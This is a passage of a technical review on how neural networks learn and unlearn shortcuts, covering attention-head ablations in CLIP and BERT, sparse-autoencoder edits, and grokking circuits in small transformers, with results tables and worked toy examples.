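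A head that hurts CLIP's performance on one kind of picture may help on another. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 captioned photographs to choose which heads to remove from the standard CLIP, then tested the edited model on a different retrieval benchmark. Removing the heads raised the share of queries whose top result was correct from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% on non-natural ones.

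### Heads that link a bird to its background

Labelling heads by hand takes time, and two people may disagree about a list of descriptions. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) finds shortcut and class heads automatically. Like Qiu and colleagues, it writes a head's contribution to the margin as a class part plus or minus a shortcut part. Using only pictures where bird and background conflict, it identifies the head that contributes most to each prediction. Heads that are more prominent when CLIP is wrong count as shortcut heads, and those more prominent when it is right count as class heads.

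They then change both kinds of head. They replace the output of the shortcut heads with its average. To strengthen the class heads, they ask GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, turn each difference into a direction in CLIP's text space, and double the part of the head's output along that direction. In the sum, removing shortcut heads lowers *s*, while strengthening class heads raises *c*. Yeo and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

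| Change | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Location heads removed, chosen by hand | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Shortcut heads removed | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Class heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Most of the gain comes from strengthening the core signal. On ViT-L, removing shortcut heads added 7 points and strengthening class heads added 28, so a large rise in worst-group accuracy is weak evidence that a method has removed the shortcut. The comparison with random heads does not isolate the effect of removal either, because it also strengthened the random heads, some of which may have carried background information.

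When Yeo and colleagues repeated the method of Gandelsman and colleagues, ViT-L reached 61.8%, compared with 72.9% in the original. They used the class description "A photo of a" instead of "An image of a", and their unmodified network also scored about 3 points lower. Different hand labels could account for some of the remaining gap.

The automatic search depends on pictures in which the two cues conflict. When Yeo and colleagues searched all pictures, the method confused class heads with shortcut heads in ViT-B, and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. If a picture's cues agree, both push towards the same answer, so a head's contribution to the margin doesn't show which cue it carries.

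Yeo and colleagues conclude that the shortcut heads found by this search encode the association between a background and a type of bird, not simply the background. When they asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird, different heads contributed most to correct answers, and ablating those heads reduced background recognition much more than ablating the shortcut heads did. Ablating the shortcut heads also caused little loss when CLIP had to name bird and background together, as in "A photo of a landbird on ocean". One head can thus contain information about the background while another does more to convert that information into a prediction of bird type.

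They did not find this division for gender, where the same heads represented gender and linked it to an occupation. They measured the accuracy gap between men and women on generated pictures of people at work, using the ten most biased occupations. In ViT-B, removing the shortcut heads reduced the gap from 74 points to 44, and strengthening the class heads as well reduced it to 10.

The heads found on Waterbirds were much less useful on CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of animals in unusual habitats. Removing the same shortcut heads and strengthening the class heads raised accuracy from 54.8% to 55.2% in ViT-B and from 72.7% to 73.8% in ViT-H. CounterAnimal has 45 kinds of animal, and CLIP had to choose among 1,000 classes, which makes it harder to decide which differences to strengthen. The gain may also be small because the background affects these predictions through other heads.

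### Removing features inside the network

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, edited the residual stream itself. On each layer of a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that expands 768 activations into 49,152 rarely active features. They then set to zero the features that were more active on average when the shortcut was present than when it was absent. Later layers process the edited stream, so the edit also removes the influence these features have through those layers.

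Joseph and colleagues used validation data to decide how many features to remove, under two rules. The strict rule looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together, while the relaxed rule let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4% to improve the worst group. They tested on Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA, the task was to recognise gender and the shortcut was blond hair, the reverse of the usual setup.

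| Data set | Worst-group accuracy, unmodified | Strict rule, best layer | Relaxed rule, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |

The relaxed gain on Waterbirds is unlikely to be a general effect of removing parts of the network, since removing random features left worst-group accuracy between 22.1% and 22.6% in every layer. Removing individual neurons chosen by the same rule from the original network did not change worst-group accuracy. Even the best edit left the network wrong on almost two thirds of its worst group, and much of the shortcut probably remained.

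Editing autoencoder features in the last two layers raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by at most 1.4 points, although removing late heads produced large gains in other CLIP models. Removing a head takes out what that one component adds to the network's running total, while an autoencoder extracts features from the total after the contributions have merged. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as land and water become entangled with other features as they pass through the network, so they are easier to remove in early layers, while localised cues such as blond hair are easier to remove later.

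## Can the core mechanism be built on top of the shortcut?

Most of the experiments on CLIP changed only what an attention head adds to the final image vector, so they could not have detected later layers using the shortcut's output to compute the core feature. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for this in BERT by removing heads completely, which also changed the input to every later layer. They concluded that BERT learns to handle misleading sentences by adding heads that depend on the heads it already uses for the shortcut. The dependence is clear in their data, but the added heads may depend on something that the shortcut and the core mechanism share, rather than on the shortcut itself.

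### Word overlap and the HANS test

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The usual training set is MultiNLI, which has about 393,000 sentence pairs.

The shortcut in this case is word overlap. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label in MultiNLI is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule holds for 89% of such pairs. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can fit those with a second shortcut, without learning to compare sentence structure.

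The HANS test set was built to separate the real task from the rule that a premise implies any hypothesis made only of its words. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although both hypotheses use only words from their premises. Getting both right requires keeping track of who did what to whom. HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates, half of them entailed. It also covers two narrower rules, which treat any unbroken stretch of the premise, or any complete clause in it, as implied. The clause rule fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", which does not imply "The actor slept".

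A model that follows these rules gets every entailed pair right and every other pair wrong. BERT came close to this, scoring 0% on subject-object swaps such as the example with the doctors and the lawyer, whereas three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. McCoy and colleagues thought BERT probably had the necessary knowledge, because the same version does well on tests that require telling subjects from objects. They suggested that training on MultiNLI had not taught it how to apply this knowledge to inference.

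### Ordinary accuracy first, HANS later

BERT's score on HANS varies greatly between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on the subject-object swaps in HANS ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

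*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass through the training data, whereas accuracy on MultiNLI stops rising after about three. The late gains came from the exceptions to the shortcut in the training set, which are pairs that share many words but where the first sentence does not entail the second. The loss on these pairs took more than 15 passes to approach zero, much longer than the average loss. When Tu and colleagues deleted enough of them from the training data, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS, while deleting the same number of random pairs did no harm.

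BERT learned in the same order as the networks trained on strings of signs, which also learned the core feature late and from a small minority of examples. This order also resembles grokking, which *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) explains as a competition between two subnetworks. BERT might likewise begin with a subnetwork for word overlap and switch to a separate one for syntax. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether, as this account predicts, the subnetworks share no components and the smallest part of BERT that matches the full model shrinks as accuracy on HANS rises.

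### Pruning the same model many times

The pruning search switches off a target share of BERT's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers while keeping the predictions close to those of the full model. Each head and layer has a switch that can take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, so gradient descent can adjust it. At the end, a threshold sets each switch fully on or off. BERT's weights stay frozen throughout.

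A head that is off outputs its average over the training data (mean ablation), so later layers lose its information about the particular sentence but still receive an input of roughly the usual size.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran the search with 12 random seeds at each of two sparsity targets. With half the components off, the subnetworks came within 3 points of the full model on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on clauses after "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork scored 50.2% on these clauses but 19.5% on subject-object swaps, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%. With 70% of the components off, accuracy on MultiNLI was still 74% to 76%, but almost every subnetwork followed the heuristic on nearly all the misleading pairs, so a small part of BERT is enough to run the shortcut.

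Nine attention heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, appeared in all 24 subnetworks. If 12 subnetworks each kept a random 30% of the 144 heads, the expected number shared by all 12 would be 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008. The nine heads also appeared in subnetworks taken from BERT just before its accuracy on HANS began to rise. Four of them attend to words that occur in both sentences. Others attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker that separates the sentences.

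They also measured the model's effective size during training, meaning the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within 3 points of the full model's. It stayed about the same for MultiNLI but grew sharply for HANS as accuracy rose. If the model were switching to a smaller subnetwork, its effective size would have shrunk.

The shared heads rule out two fully disjoint subnetworks, and the growth suggests that BERT adds components to the ones it already has. But neither result shows whether the core mechanism builds on the shortcut's output or runs in parallel, with the two outputs summed. Parallel mechanisms could also share some early heads, and the number of components involved would also grow as training added the second mechanism.

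### Removing the core heads

The clearest evidence for dependence comes from removing core heads from the full model one at a time. The table gives accuracy on MultiNLI and on four kinds of misleading, non-entailed pairs from HANS. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

| Removed | MultiNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
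|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| These three together | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |
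| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |

Removing head 0 of layer 4 nearly halves accuracy on subject-object swaps, and removing three core heads nearly eliminates it. If the two mechanisms simply added up, removing shortcut heads should instead raise accuracy on misleading pairs, as removing location heads did in CLIP. General damage to the network probably doesn't explain the losses, because accuracy on MultiNLI drops by only 2.9 points. However, the table doesn't include a comparison with three non-core heads removed at once.

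Bhaskar and colleagues describe the losses as superadditive, meaning that the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate ones. This is true of swaps, where the separate losses sum to 75.8 points and the joint loss is 83.1, and narrowly true of prepositional phrases. For clauses after "if", however, the joint loss is 12.9 points, less than the 21.1-point sum of the separate losses, so the functions of the three heads seem to partly overlap there.

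### A shortcut or a shared ingredient

With the three heads removed, BERT answers "entailment" on 96.4% of the swaps. It then relies more on word overlap than before, even though those heads supposedly belong to the shortcut. In a strict stack, where the core mechanism takes the shortcut's only signal as its input, removing that signal should disable both.

One explanation is that these early heads find matching words, which both mechanisms need. To reject "The lawyer visited the doctors", a model has to locate the lawyer and the doctors in the premise and compare their roles there. The shortcut needs only a rough signal that the words recur, which other heads may also supply.

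Suppose head A finds exactly which words match between two sentences, and head B detects only that the sentences share many words. Each adds 1 to the entailment score when the sentences overlap. A later head uses A's output to check whether the matched words have swapped roles, and subtracts 5 if they have.

| | Entailment score, ordinary overlapping pair | Entailment score, swapped pair |
|---|---|---|
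| Full network | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 |
| Head A removed | 1 | 1 |

Removing A leaves the ordinary pair correct, with a smaller margin. The swapped pair goes from correct to wrong, because the later, role-checking head has lost its input while B still pushes towards entailment. The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the ablation table. "Built on top of the shortcut" can mean using one of the shortcut's components or using its prediction. In this example, the role-checking head depends on A, which is part of the shortcut, but not on the shortcut's prediction.

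Bhaskar and colleagues found some support for this reading in a second task. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases in question pairs from Quora, where high word overlap usually indicates a paraphrase. The misleading pairs use the same words in a different order, as in "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?". Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them also belonged to the core for natural language inference. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may already have detected repeated words before fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning did not create the matching heads for the shortcut, and the shortcut lies in how later layers use them.

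### Why deleting shortcut heads can backfire

Pruning BERT can identify the heads that a purely heuristic subnetwork needs, but deleting those heads to make the model more robust would probably make it worse, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out. The core mechanism may also use a head that takes part in the shortcut, so any test of the deletion has to include examples where the two cues conflict.

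Some core heads do have the expected effect. Removing head 11 of layer 8 raised accuracy on all four kinds of misleading pair, by 0.7 to 4.6 points, and removing head 10 of layer 10 raised accuracy on clauses after "if" by 8.1 points. Each removal also lowered MultiNLI accuracy by about 2 points. Both heads are in late layers, so fewer heads come after them to use their output. The five core heads in the table, three early and two late, fit a simple pattern in which early heads supply information that late heads help turn into an answer. This pattern was found after the fact, in one model.

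The gains may be partly an artefact of the test set. Every misleading pair in the table is non-entailed, so any change that makes BERT less likely to answer "entailment" will raise these scores, even if BERT gets no better at comparing sentences. A fair test would also include entailed pairs with high overlap.

Training can reduce the use of the shortcut without deleting anything. *UNMASK* (2026) fine-tuned BERT with product of experts, which combines the model with a predictor that uses only the shortcuts, so that the model learns mostly from what the shortcuts don't explain. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs with word overlap rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. The improvement varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points across three seeds. The method doesn't require knowing which heads carry the shortcut, and it allows the network to keep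 using word matching for the core task.

### Paraphrases, RoBERTa and GPT-2

The paraphrase results agree with the inference results but are weaker. The full model classified only 14.8% of the misleading pairs correctly, so it had barely learned a core mechanism. Removing head 0 of layer 4 reduced accuracy on these pairs to 3.3%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 91.2% to 90.2%. Removing this head did the most damage, as it did on inference, and removing head 5 of layer 2 did the second most.

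RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text. It scored 99.4% on subject-object swaps, and its effective size again grew as it generalised. Eleven heads appeared in all its subnetworks. Removing one of them, head 11 of layer 6, lowered accuracy on swaps to 89.8% and on prepositional phrases from 93.2% to 73.9%, but left MultiNLI accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of six others lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points on clauses after a verb such as "believed", where the full model scored 72.6%, but by at most about 4 points on swaps. Two removals raised accuracy on clauses after "if" by about 4 points.

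GPT-2 is harder to interpret. The small version, with 117 million weights, did poorly on almost all the misleading pairs even after ten passes through the data, and only clauses after "if" were worth analysing. Twelve heads appeared in all its subnetworks. Some removals lowered accuracy on these clauses and others raised it:

| Removed from GPT-2 | MultiNLI | Clause after "if" (not entailed) | Clause after "since" (entailed) |
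|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 47.4% | 88.8% |
| Layer 1, head 0 | 81.2% | 34.5% | 92.4% |
| Layer 4, head 9 | 81.4% | 34.5% | 91.9% |
| Layer 5, head 5 | 80.7% | 57.6% | 85.1% |

The two columns on the right move in opposite directions. Removing the first two heads makes GPT-2 more likely to answer "entailment", which helps on the entailed clauses and hurts on the others. Removing the last head makes it less likely to. Heads that each push the answer one way or the other would produce this pattern without any head reading another's output. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has learned heuristics for contradiction as well as for entailment. Such opposing heuristics would be closer to separate contributions added in parallel than to one mechanism built on top of another.

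They also note that they studied only text classification and that all their models are small, so models with 7 billion weights or more may generalise differently. They add that they analyse whole heads and whole feed-forward layers, and one head can do several jobs, so removing it may destroy a useful computation along with a harmful one.

### Shortcuts that later work can do without

Some shortcuts in language models have no core mechanism that depends on them. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted certain actors' names into about 0.3% of the training reviews, each always with the same label. On test reviews, replacing the original name with one associated with the wrong label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average.

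Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect of an actor's name on the classification by replacing activations along chosen paths with those from a review containing a neutral name. The first feed-forward layer retrieves information about the actor at the position of the name. A few heads in the last two layers, mainly head 2 of layer 11, then copy it to the position where the model gives its answer. These paths alone reproduced 57% of the loss on positive reviews containing the "bad" actor. Disabling these heads weakened the shortcut considerably and hardly changed the rest of the classification.

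The difference from BERT probably comes from the tasks. The core mechanism for judging whether a film review is favourable doesn't need the actor's name, but the one for judging whether one sentence follows from another has to match their words. The location of the heads matters too, because no later attention head can use the output of a head in GPT-2's last layer.

A finer kind of ablation can separate the two uses of a head. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya in *Deneb-Vritra*. Laya is a model with 421 million weights that chooses between options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. The description determines the right answer, and the name is the shortcut. When they moved each name to another option's description, their fine-tuned version of the model followed the name on 58.8% of 951 questions.

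In their main test, they blocked attention from each option's marker, where the model reads off the option's score, to the words of that option's name. They removed no heads and left every other connection intact. On a sample of 320 questions, doing this in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut the share of answers that followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2%. On the same questions with the original names, accuracy went from 90.3% to 90.0%. The model could therefore answer from the descriptions without this connection to the names, as a parallel sum predicts. But some descriptions repeat the option's name, so the model may still have read the name there.

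Khan and colleagues then tested versions trained on data in which some names were shuffled. These versions followed the name much less often, but blocking the marker's attention to the descriptions raised the share again, to 56–58%. The shortcut was still in place, but the descriptions had more influence on the output. All the questions were synthetic and labelled by another language model. Of the 12 predictions that the team had written down in advance and could score, nine were wrong, including the one about which layers the model would read the names in.

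### Early solutions and later ones

The subnetworks in BERT had to match the full model's predictions, so the search did not favour parts of the network that generalised better than the whole. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, looked for such a part directly. They trained a small transformer from scratch to translate English sentences into Japanese or convert them into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

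The full model translated 47.0% of the new sentences correctly. Kumon and Yanaka selected a subnetwork by its performance on sentences of this kind, and it reached 91.4% while still scoring 99.8% on ordinary test sentences. Part of the network therefore held a much better solution than the full model's output showed, which is possible when mechanisms run in parallel and their outputs are added. The subnetwork used syntactic information, and its accuracy collapsed in most cases when Kumon and Yanaka erased that information from the activations. But it also still relied on a simpler method that the network had learned early in training and that did not follow the syntactic structure. Whether the later solution uses the output of the early one or adds to it remains open.

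Most evidence on word overlap in larger models is behavioural. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) found that conventionally fine-tuned large language models often gave low confidence to the correct answer on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, and attributed this to word overlap. This shows that the shortcut survives in larger models, but not which heads compute it or what depends on them.

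Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tracked two mechanisms for picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt as language models trained. The simpler mechanism, induction heads, finds an earlier passage that matches the current one and copies what followed it. The more complex one, function-vector heads, computes a representation of the task. In ablations on 12 language models, performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of the function-vector heads had started as induction heads and changed during training.

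Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simple mechanism makes the complex one easier to learn. This is only an analogy for shortcuts, because copying is not a misleading cue, but it suggests another way a core mechanism could grow out of a shortcut, in which a head learns the shortcut first and later switches to the core mechanism. Because the head would no longer perform its old role, ablating the finished model would show no dependence on the simple mechanism, even if training could not have reached the complex one without it. In BERT, by contrast, the early heads kept attending to repeated words, and the finished model still needed them.

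## When does a network switch cleanly from one mechanism to another?

BERT and CLIP combine a shortcut with a better mechanism and keep using both. The strongest evidence that a network can give up one mechanism for another comes from grokking, the delayed jump from memorising training examples to answering new ones correctly. The memorising mechanism works alongside the one that replaces it for thousands of passes through the training data before it ends up with almost no influence on the output.

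### Memorising sums and computing them

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon answered all the training questions correctly, while its accuracy on the others stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

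By then the network was computing the sums with rotations. For a frequency *k*, it represented the number *a* by the angle 2π*ka*/113. Adding the angles for *a* and *b* gives the angle for *a* + *b*, and because angles repeat after a full circle, the sum is automatically taken modulo 113. The logit for each candidate answer *c* is made up of terms of the form cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which all equal 1 at the right answer and largely cancel at the others. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

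Nanda and colleagues separated the rotations from the memorised answers by splitting the logits into frequencies, much as a sound can be split into pure tones, and setting some of them to zero. The rotations need only the five key frequencies. Memorised answers should spread over all frequencies, so removing five should affect them little. The researchers could therefore measure how well memorisation works alone by the loss on training questions without the key frequencies, and how well the rotations work alone by the loss with only those frequencies.

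| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss without the key frequencies | Loss with only the key frequencies | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat and high |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 passes, the network held both memorised answers and a growing rotation circuit. Its answers to the training questions came to depend less on memorisation and more on the rotations, but neither training nor test accuracy showed the change. Test accuracy rose only during the clean-up, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed most of the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised part as noise that had hampered the general algorithm until then.

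The clean-up was nearly complete. In the finished network, removing any key frequency raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The rest therefore still did slight harm, but the loss was only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ before that removal, too small for the harm to have come close to changing an answer.

This test works because the rotation circuit uses few frequencies, but some networks that learn the task use many. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention use half as many frequencies as there are numbers, so with 113 numbers they use all 56 distinct frequencies. Other training settings lead to different circuits for the same sums.

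### A gradual shift that looks like a jump

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, model the network's logits as the sum of the logits from a generalising circuit and a memorising one. On a training question, the two circuits add *g* and *m* to the logit of the right answer, so the margin is *g* + *m*. On a new question, the generalising circuit still adds *g* to the right answer, but the memorising circuit adds *m* to a wrong answer, so the margin is *g* − *m*. These are the same margins as for a core feature and a shortcut, with every training question as a majority example and every new question as a minority example.

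Their formulas show why a smooth change inside the network can look abrupt from outside. The table uses invented strengths that always sum to 12, with 113 possible answers:

| Generalising strength *g* | Memorising strength *m* | Probability of the right answer, training question | Probability of the right answer, new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 7 | 99.9% | 11% |
| 6 | 6 | 99.9% | 44% |
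| 7 | 5 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 9 | 3 | 99.9% | 98% |

The training loss depends only on the sum of the two circuits' outputs, so it does not favour either circuit. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favours the more efficient one, which produces the same logits with smaller weights. The memorising circuit has to store another answer for each additional training question, so it needs larger weights as the data grows. The generalising circuit's rotations need weights of the same size however many questions there are. Grokking then requires the generalising circuit to be more efficient but slower to learn.

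The claim about weight size was tested by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that over 95% of the logits came from the rotations. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights when they had more examples to store, while the generalising networks needed weights of about the same size regardless of the amount of data.

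If weight decay favours whichever mechanism needs smaller weights, a network should memorise when it has fewer than some critical number of examples, and the switch should be reversible. Varma and colleagues took networks that had reached 100% test accuracy on the full data set and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the networks already answered every example in it correctly. The threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts.

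Near the critical size, a mixture of mechanisms can last. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed there for millions of passes before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues expect that many of the unfinished runs would also have generalised with more training.

### Does the losing circuit disappear?

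Varma and colleagues also prove under what conditions the lowest-loss network keeps some of the less efficient circuit. Let *P* be the size of the weights that a circuit needs at strength 1, and suppose that strength *w* needs weights of size *w*^(1/*κ*)*P*. This form comes from simple networks with *κ* layers, where doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^*κ*. Weight decay penalises the square of the size, so the penalty is proportional to *w*^(2/*κ*)*P*².

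If *κ* is 2 or more, doubling a circuit's strength at most doubles its cost, so it is cheapest to put all the strength in the most efficient circuit, and the others go to exactly zero. If *κ* is below 2, a circuit's cost grows faster than its strength, so it is cheaper to divide the strength among the circuits. Each circuit then gets a strength proportional to *P*^(−2*κ*/(2 − *κ*)).

Their simulation of grokking falls in the second case. It sets *κ* to 1.2 and makes the memorising circuit need weights twice as large as the generalising circuit's, so the optimal strengths are 8 to 1 in favour of the generalising circuit. A network at that optimum answers every new question correctly, but one ninth of its logit on training questions still comes from memorisation. Judged by accuracy, the network would seem to have switched mechanisms, but it still runs both circuits in parallel and sums their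 outputs.

It is uncertain which case describes a real transformer. When Varma and colleagues trained networks to convergence on data sets of different sizes, the ratio between the two circuits' logits changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude, as expected if both circuits keep some strength. At the largest sizes the memorising share was negligible. Their measure is imperfect because it counts any part of the logits that does not have the form of the rotations as memorisation, and they think it overstates the generalising circuit.

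Varma and colleagues' explanation also relies on weight decay, but other researchers have seen slower grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself similarly favors efficient circuits, but they did not test this.

### A few neurons take over from many

The takeover is easier to see in individual neurons when the task is a parity. *A Tale of Two Circuits* trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 strings of 40 signs. The correct output was the product of three of the signs, and the networks had to learn from the examples which three to multiply. To measure how many neurons a network was using, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as its predictions stayed the same.

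This number was large while the networks were memorising and fell by orders of magnitude when they began to generalise. Across five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight neurons are enough to have one for each of the eight combinations of three signs, and a more compact design needs six. The researchers suggest that the networks use something similar, but they did not check the neurons' computations.

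The winning neurons' weights were about average in size until shortly before the transition, then grew rapidly, while most other neurons' weights shrank towards zero. On their own, the remaining neurons also became worse at reproducing the network's predictions. Of all these results, this comes closest to a switch between separate subnetworks. In BERT, by contrast, the smallest sufficient subnetwork grew as the model learned to generalise.

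The network's training loss helps explain why the old neurons fade. The loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, so if the network already classifies its training strings with that margin, a second mechanism can't reduce the loss, and weight decay shrinks the weights that aren't needed. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but even then the more efficient circuit can provide the larger margin with a smaller weight-decay penalty.

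Even the early subnetwork may do more than memorise. In a separate experiment on modular addition, test accuracy before grokking was above chance, at about the level a network would reach by looking up *b* + *a* when asked for *a* + *b*. On division, where order matters, test accuracy was near zero.

### Why memorisation goes and a shortcut stays

A memorised answer helps with only one training example, so a network that memorises has more to store as the data grow. A simple shortcut, such as a rule linking water to "waterbird", serves thousands of pictures and gets no harder to store when more pictures with the same agreement rate are added. On the efficiency account, a larger training set should therefore drive out memorisation but leave the shortcut in place. The networks of Qiu and colleagues fit this expectation, since at an agreement rate of 0.9 they kept the shortcut despite weight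 decay and an unlimited supply of new strings.

The experiments test only half of this argument. Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm needed for memorisation and for rotations, but not for a cue like a background. Their theorem does not cover such cues either, because it assumes that all circuits give identical logits on the training data, while a shortcut and a core mechanism disagree on every minority example.

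Disagreements between the shortcut and core mechanisms also limit how much of the shortcut is worth keeping, which is why it can fade at a low agreement rate. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation of modular addition requires one group of circuits that is fast to learn but inefficient and another that is slow to learn but efficient. A background cue is probably both fast to learn and efficient, so the same trade-off may not apply.

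### Positional shortcut or induction head

The variety of the training data can determine which mechanism a network learns, even if the shortcut is right on every training example. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which a special trigger token appears twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed the first trigger after the second. An induction head does this by finding the earlier trigger.

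In the training sequences, the same number of irrelevant tokens comes right before each of the two triggers. With three before each, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model can therefore learn to attend from position 9 to position 5 without using the trigger. This positional shortcut fails on test sequences with unequal gaps.

Kawata and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer after a single large training step on each of its two weight matrices. The attention weights then contain both mechanisms. Each gap length *ℓ* strengthens its own positional link, while all lengths strengthen the same induction head. If *q* is the share of sequences with gap *ℓ*, the strongest positional link relative to the induction head is about

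*R* = max(*q*/*ℓ*) / Σ(*q*/*ℓ*)

*R* is 1 with a single length and 0.27 with lengths from 3 to 8 in equal shares. The model provably generalises when *R* is below a threshold, and provably fails on some test sequences when *R* is above another threshold of the same order. Both thresholds fall in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens, because the triggers divide the induction signal among them.

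In this theory, "switch" means that networks trained on different data behave differently. No network has to abandon a mechanism it has learned. When all gaps had length 3, the trained weights contained an induction component, but it was weaker than the link from position 9 to position 5. With varied gaps, many positional links remained, but each was weaker. Attention exponentiates its scores, so a mechanism with a moderately higher score can have nearly all the influence, and behaviour can change sharply while the weights still hold a mixture.

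The theorem covers only this simplified training. In a three-layer transformer trained in the usual way, more varied gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps, but the transition was less sharp.

### Two strategies that share a layer

A network can also reverse its behaviour while reusing half of its mechanism. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labelled images, and the model had to label a third from the same class as one of them. It could copy the matching image's label, which is a form of in-context learning, or recall the label for that class, since the labels never changed during training.

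Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the sequence to test which strategy the model was using. A model that copies then gives the swapped label, while one that recalls gives the label from training. Copying dominated early and recall dominated at the end, but both were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Unusually, recall worked only if the right label appeared somewhere in the sequence, even next to the wrong image.

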